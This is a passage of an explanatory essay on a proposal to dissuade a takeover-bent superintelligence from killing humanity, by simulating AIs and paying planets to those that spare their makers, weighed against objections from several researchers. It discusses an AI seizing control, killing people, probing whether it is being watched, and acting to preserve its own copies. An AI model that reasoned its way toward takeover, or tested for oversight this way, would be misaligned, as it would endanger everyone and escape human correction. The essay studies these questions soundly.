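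The loss could be larger if other civilisations are expanding towards us, since each year of delay would let them take territory the AI could have had. Matolcsi argues that they must be at least 100 million light-years away, or they would already have taken the Earth, and that the AI would therefore lose at most one part in 100 million a year. That is about 150 galaxies, so with a reward of 1,500 galaxies, the AI would again have to be more than 1/11 sure that it was simulated. His limit seems a little low. The volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius, so if the AI and its neighbours would meet halfway, a year's delay would lose it about three parts in 100 million. That would raise the threshold to 23 percent.

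The danger of sparing humans might matter more to the AI than the delay. One critic notes that humans might build a second AI for as long as they are around. If sparing them added even a one in a million chance of losing everything, the AI's expected loss would be 15,000 galaxies, ten times the payment, and it would accept only if p was above 91 percent. Matolcsi's terms allow the AI to stop people from building rivals, which should make the risk small once it has firm control, but they protect it much less while it is still fighting for control. He would pay less the more people it killed, but he admits that losing a few planets wouldn't stop it from using nuclear weapons if they made its victory more likely.

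### Could the survivors afford it?

Matolcsi's plan works like insurance between worlds, in which civilisations that succeed cover those that fail. Suppose a share s of civilisations succeed, each gives simulated AIs resources worth T planets in total, and the AI in each failed civilisation gives up one planet by sparing its makers. An AI that weighs the outcomes across all these worlds together gains by accepting if sT > 1 − s, or equivalently if T > (1 − s)/s.

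| Share of civilisations that succeed | Total payment needed from each one |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 planet |
| 10% | more than 9 planets |
| 1% | more than 99 planets |
| One in a million | about a million planets |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² planets |

The last row comes from Soares. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events among particles split the world into branches. Soares thinks humanity's success or failure is probably already settled by facts that are the same in nearly all the branches that start from today, such as how hard it is to align an AI. A 20 percent chance of success then reflects our ignorance of those facts, and doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in a fifth of the branches. If humanity is heading for failure, and it would take the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses to save it, the survivors make up 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches. On Ord's figures,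 the survivors in each of those branches could reach about 1.5 × 10²¹ stars. Divided among all the failed branches, the survivors' stars would come to about a twenty-fifth of a star per branch.

Matolcsi and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reply that 2⁻⁷⁵ is far too small if the branches separated several decades ago. Tiny chance events decide which children people conceive, and so who later becomes a president or a scientist. Suppose one researcher's career lowers the risk of disaster by one in 10 billion, and a single toss decided whether that researcher was born. That toss alone changes the share of successful branches by nearly 4 trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. So anyone who thinks a career in AI safety is worthwhile should expect the survivors to be less rare than Soares suggests. Soares accepts that 75 tosses made 50 years ago could very likely have changed the outcome, but he doubts that tosses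 could save people who are already watching the AI's factories spread.

The rescuers also needn't be other versions of the same people. Greenblatt cautiously guesses that species that evolved, as ours did, end up controlling 1 percent of everything and would use a millionth of that to save others like themselves. That is one part in 100 million of everything, which is more than enough to trade for a planet. Soares expects better-run civilisations to avoid such an insurance pool, much as an insurer would turn away a lifelong smoker with a large tumour. Greenblatt answers that one can buy the policy at the age of ten, before anybody knows who will smoke. This works only if the successful civilisations reason like updateless agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning how they turned out.

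Soares had another reason to doubt that payments would reach the right AIs. A distant civilisation doesn't know which dangerous AIs really exist, so it would have to spread its offers over an immense number of possible ones. Most would differ from the real AI in many details, and an AI that examined its own history closely might conclude that it was much more likely to be real. He compared this to gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber. It is easy to invent a plausible position for every molecule, but if you ran the gas backwards from those invented positions, it would almost never return to the corner.

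Matolcsi answered that the AI can't tell a real history from a well-made imitation either. If half of all civilisations succeeded and each ran two simulations, a young AI should be two-thirds sure that it was simulated. Learning the strength of its planet's gravity or the name of its maker wouldn't change that, since such details are equally unlikely in real and simulated worlds. The two men decided to settle the argument with a bet, but Soares gave way while they were working out the terms. He changed his mind because a successful civilisation needn't invent any histories. It could wait until a real species within its territory was about to release a dangerous AI, and make the offer to that AI.

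He still thinks that if anything of humanity survives, it will more likely be because the AI stored copies of human minds and later sold them to sympathetic aliens, which doesn't require any simulations.

This calculation also limits which rules a simulator could enforce. Sparing one planet is an extremely small demand. If the rule instead required the AI to give up half of its universe, and half of all civilisations succeeded, each successful civilisation would have to hand over more than half of its own universe. If only a tenth succeeded, each would have to hand over four and a half universes. An AI that wants as much as it can get would therefore require far more than anyone could offer before it accepted a ban on expansion.

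An AI with modest wants would be much easier to win over with an offer. Matolcsi suggests that if it cared only about its own survival, the simulators could ask it to hand its world over to a new AI that shared human values and would protect the old one. They would guarantee its survival if it complied, give it a 50 percent chance if it merely left people alone, and at most 25 percent if it harmed them needlessly. Greenblatt objects that other simulators would make offers to such an AI too, so humans should not expect to get much from it. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of the plan was less likely to work.

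### More simulations or bigger payments?

A successful civilisation with 10 million planets to offer could run a million simulations and offer ten planets in each, or run one and offer all 10 million. The first plan makes a young AI much more confident that it is simulated. Greenblatt argues that this shouldn't matter to a sensible AI. If it cares how many paperclips exist in total, it gains 10 million planets' worth either way by being the kind of AI that accepts.

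The AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq raises an objection that depends on this point. An AI that wins could also run simulations, showing its younger self a world in which killing everyone has no bad consequences. Suppose humans win in one world out of 1,000 and run 10,000 simulations there, each with a reward of one planet. A young AI should then be about 91 percent sure that humans are simulating it. But if the AIs in the other 999 worlds each run 100 counter-simulations, its confidence falls to 9 percent. The more often AIs win, the more easily their simulations can outnumber the humans'.

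An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should ignore the counter-simulations, because they don't change what it gains or loses by sparing its makers. It still loses 999 planets in the worlds where it wins and gains 10,000 in the one where humans win. The victorious AI could offer its copies planets for refusing to spare humans, but it would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, so refusing produces no extra paperclips. Offering more than the humans would be worthwhile only for somebody who wanted the Earth's people dead more than Matolcsi and his friends want them alive.

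Bushnaq's objection is much stronger if the AI cares about what happens to itself, such as whether it survives or how much reward it experiences. Such an AI cares how many of its copies live well, and a victorious AI could look after far more copies than the humans could. Nelson foresaw this in 2007, when he listed an AI that simulates itself many times as one way his plan could fail.

Matolcsi would still run a large number of simulations, because the first AI to seize power may not reason as an ideal agent would. It might respond more to the chance that it is being watched than to an argument about total paperclips in other worlds. Running the simulations would take very few resources compared with the payments.

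### Who else might be watching?

Soares accepts that copies of our world probably exist in simulations somewhere, but sees no particular reason to think their owners reward kindness to humans. The owners could just as well reward an AI for achieving its own goals, or for filling space with molecular corkscrews.

If unfriendly simulators rewarded an AI as generously as friendly ones, its choice would depend on the difference between how many there were of each. Suppose the AI is 50 percent sure that it is simulated, and every simulator who cares what happens to humans offers a reward of ten planets, some for sparing them and some for killing them. The AI should spare humans if the share of simulators who want this exceeds the share who want the opposite by more than 10 percentage points. The other simulators, who want something unrelated, such as corkscrews, or are only curious, don't affect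 the choice unless sparing humans interferes with what they want.

Matolcsi expects the friendly ones to be well ahead. An AI that asked who would bother to simulate the Earth just before an AI took over would think first of civilisations descended from the Earth or from somewhere like it. Some of these would be human and some would be AIs that had killed their makers, but the human ones would have at least as good a motive to run the simulation. His written proposal is also meant as evidence, for any AI that reads it, that some humans sincerely wanted to run such simulations before they knew how things would turn out. *Message to Any Future AI* has the same purpose, and calls itself an "Easter egg", a hidden message for an AI to find.

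A critic asks why humans don't already follow the same logic. Crows are clever, so in some other history their descendants might have built a superintelligence. Perhaps those descendants simulate worlds where apes became dominant, and reward the apes for being kind to crows. Matolcsi agrees that we should treat animals well, but doesn't expect many such simulators, because no crow ever feared losing a contest with apes and resolved to reward mercy if it won. Some of the humans who built a successful AI, however, would remember being afraid that it would kill their families.

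Matolcsi thinks his argument implies that we are probably simulated ourselves. But he can't think of anything people should do differently because of this, beyond behaving morally, and he finds that a little suspicious. An AI could reach the same conclusion and carry on with its plans. Matolcsi concedes that an AI might have no patience for such arguments, just as some shrewd politicians would have none, and might refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen.

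### Would the winners keep their word?

The plan depends on people in the distant future giving planets to AIs that would have killed them. By then those people will be safe and the gift can no longer help them, so it might seem a waste. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance for this reason. Wei Dai replies that nobody can, because nothing written today binds anyone after a superintelligence arrives. He compares such a commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, which the adult will just ignore.

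Matolcsi answers that he is asking for very little, and that a rich man might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Dai doubts the comparison holds. Money matters less to people as they grow richer, because they run out of good things to buy. But a future civilisation that wanted as many happy lives as possible could use every extra planet equally well, so giving up even a tiny share would be a real loss.

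The AI also doesn't know whether the future people will give it the ten planets. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will, it should accept when 5p is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6. The people who want to give the planets don't need to convince everyone else if they can each use a share of the universe as they choose. But if a single authority used all resources to maximize total happiness, it might give the AI nothing.

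Other readers warned Matolcsi against making any firm promise. Bargaining with AIs in other worlds may have dangers that nobody yet understands, including blackmail, and a person who has already made a promise is easier to exploit. He came to agree that nobody should promise specific actions until people know how to deal with these dangers. A weaker promise is safer for humans, but it gives the AI less reason to believe it will get its ten planets.

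### Offers, threats and tricks

Matolcsi insists that his plan is an offer. An AI that values planets does better by accepting, and if it refuses, it is no worse off than if nobody had built any simulations. Even an AI that harms people gets a computer to run on. He wants every AI to benefit from having existed, partly for moral reasons and partly because an updateless AI might refuse to give in to threats.

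Nelson called his plan deterrence, and it relies partly on punishment, because a copy that refuses never finishes its calculation. Nelson's friends are creating copies that will fail unless the AI obeys, so an AI that cares about how all its copies fare is worse off than if they had done nothing. Soares argues that an AI should ignore such a scheme, for the same reason that an updateless agent refuses other threats. People who discussed Nelson's idea later recast it as a bargain, in which friendly and rogue AIs simulate one another and each does the other a favour in the worlds where it wins.

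Even a generous offer can rest on deception. Matolcsi suggests placing some simulated AIs in worlds where the humans are unusually disorganised, to help persuade an AI that humans could have succeeded. An AI in such a world might suspect that better-organised people were running the simulation. Other simulated worlds might have a much smaller universe, so that the AI would suspect a larger one outside. He also considers tampering with the simulated AIs' reasoning so that they underestimate humanity's chances. A real AI that calculated that humans had almost no chance could then no longer trust the result. He has doubts about whether such tampering would be ethical.

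One critic warns that anyone who fools newborn superintelligences should expect retaliation from mature ones. An older superintelligence might remember being young and easy to deceive, or might want to discourage others from deceiving AIs like itself. Matolcsi replies that he isn't trying to trick any AI into acting against its own interests. This fairly describes the payments, but not altering an AI's thoughts. The plan could work without altering thoughts, and an AI that later learned the whole truth might then have little to resent, since it would have gained ten planets if it was in a simulation, or lost only one if it was in the real world.

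### The people in the simulation

A convincing simulation of the Earth might contain 8 billion people. Some would live in terror or pain, and many might die if the AI attacked. Matolcsi proposes a rule that every being the simulators create should eventually be glad to have existed. He would prefer to fill the world with actors from outside, or with beings that behave like people but feel nothing. If neither is possible without the AI noticing, he thinks the simulators should give everyone an afterlife good enough to make up for what they went through. He admits that some people think no later happiness can make up for certain harms.

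The simulators cannot replace the AI with an actor, because they want to observe the AI's real choice. If they refused on principle to simulate an AI with feelings, a real AI with feelings would know that its world was real and could do as it liked. The simulators must therefore be willing to create AIs that can suffer. Matolcsi thinks they would owe something even to the AIs that refused the deal.

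Each moral limit that the simulators accept gives the AI a clue of this kind. Matolcsi would never create an AI that was bound to be miserable, so if humans built one by accident, it might infer that no decent simulator had made it, and then kill everyone. An AI could also test its world by trying to create a miserable being and seeing whether anyone intervened. Matolcsi's rules forbid such tests, and the simulators would step in before the AI succeeded. But he would accept the risk from the miserable AI rather than allow people to create one.

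The reward raises a moral problem, because some AIs might want to do terrible things with their ten planets. Matolcsi would try to find a substitute that both sides could accept. For example, an AI that loved hunting foxes might get 30 planets instead of ten if it hunted only robot foxes that felt nothing. Compromise may be impossible with some AIs, and those AIs would have no reason to spare anyone.

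Running more simulations would create more people, even if a sensible AI would look only at the total number of planets offered. If 1 percent of civilisations succeeded, each could offer 100 planets in one simulation or ten planets in each of ten simulations. Both plans would barely satisfy an AI that values every planet equally, but the second would create 80 billion people instead of 8 billion. Greenblatt would rather avoid simulations and have a superintelligence predict what the young AI would do, if it could do so without creating anyone who feels. The AI in the real world would then have no reason to wonder whether it was in a simulation, so it would spare its makers only if it was willing to make an acausal agreement with people it would never meet.
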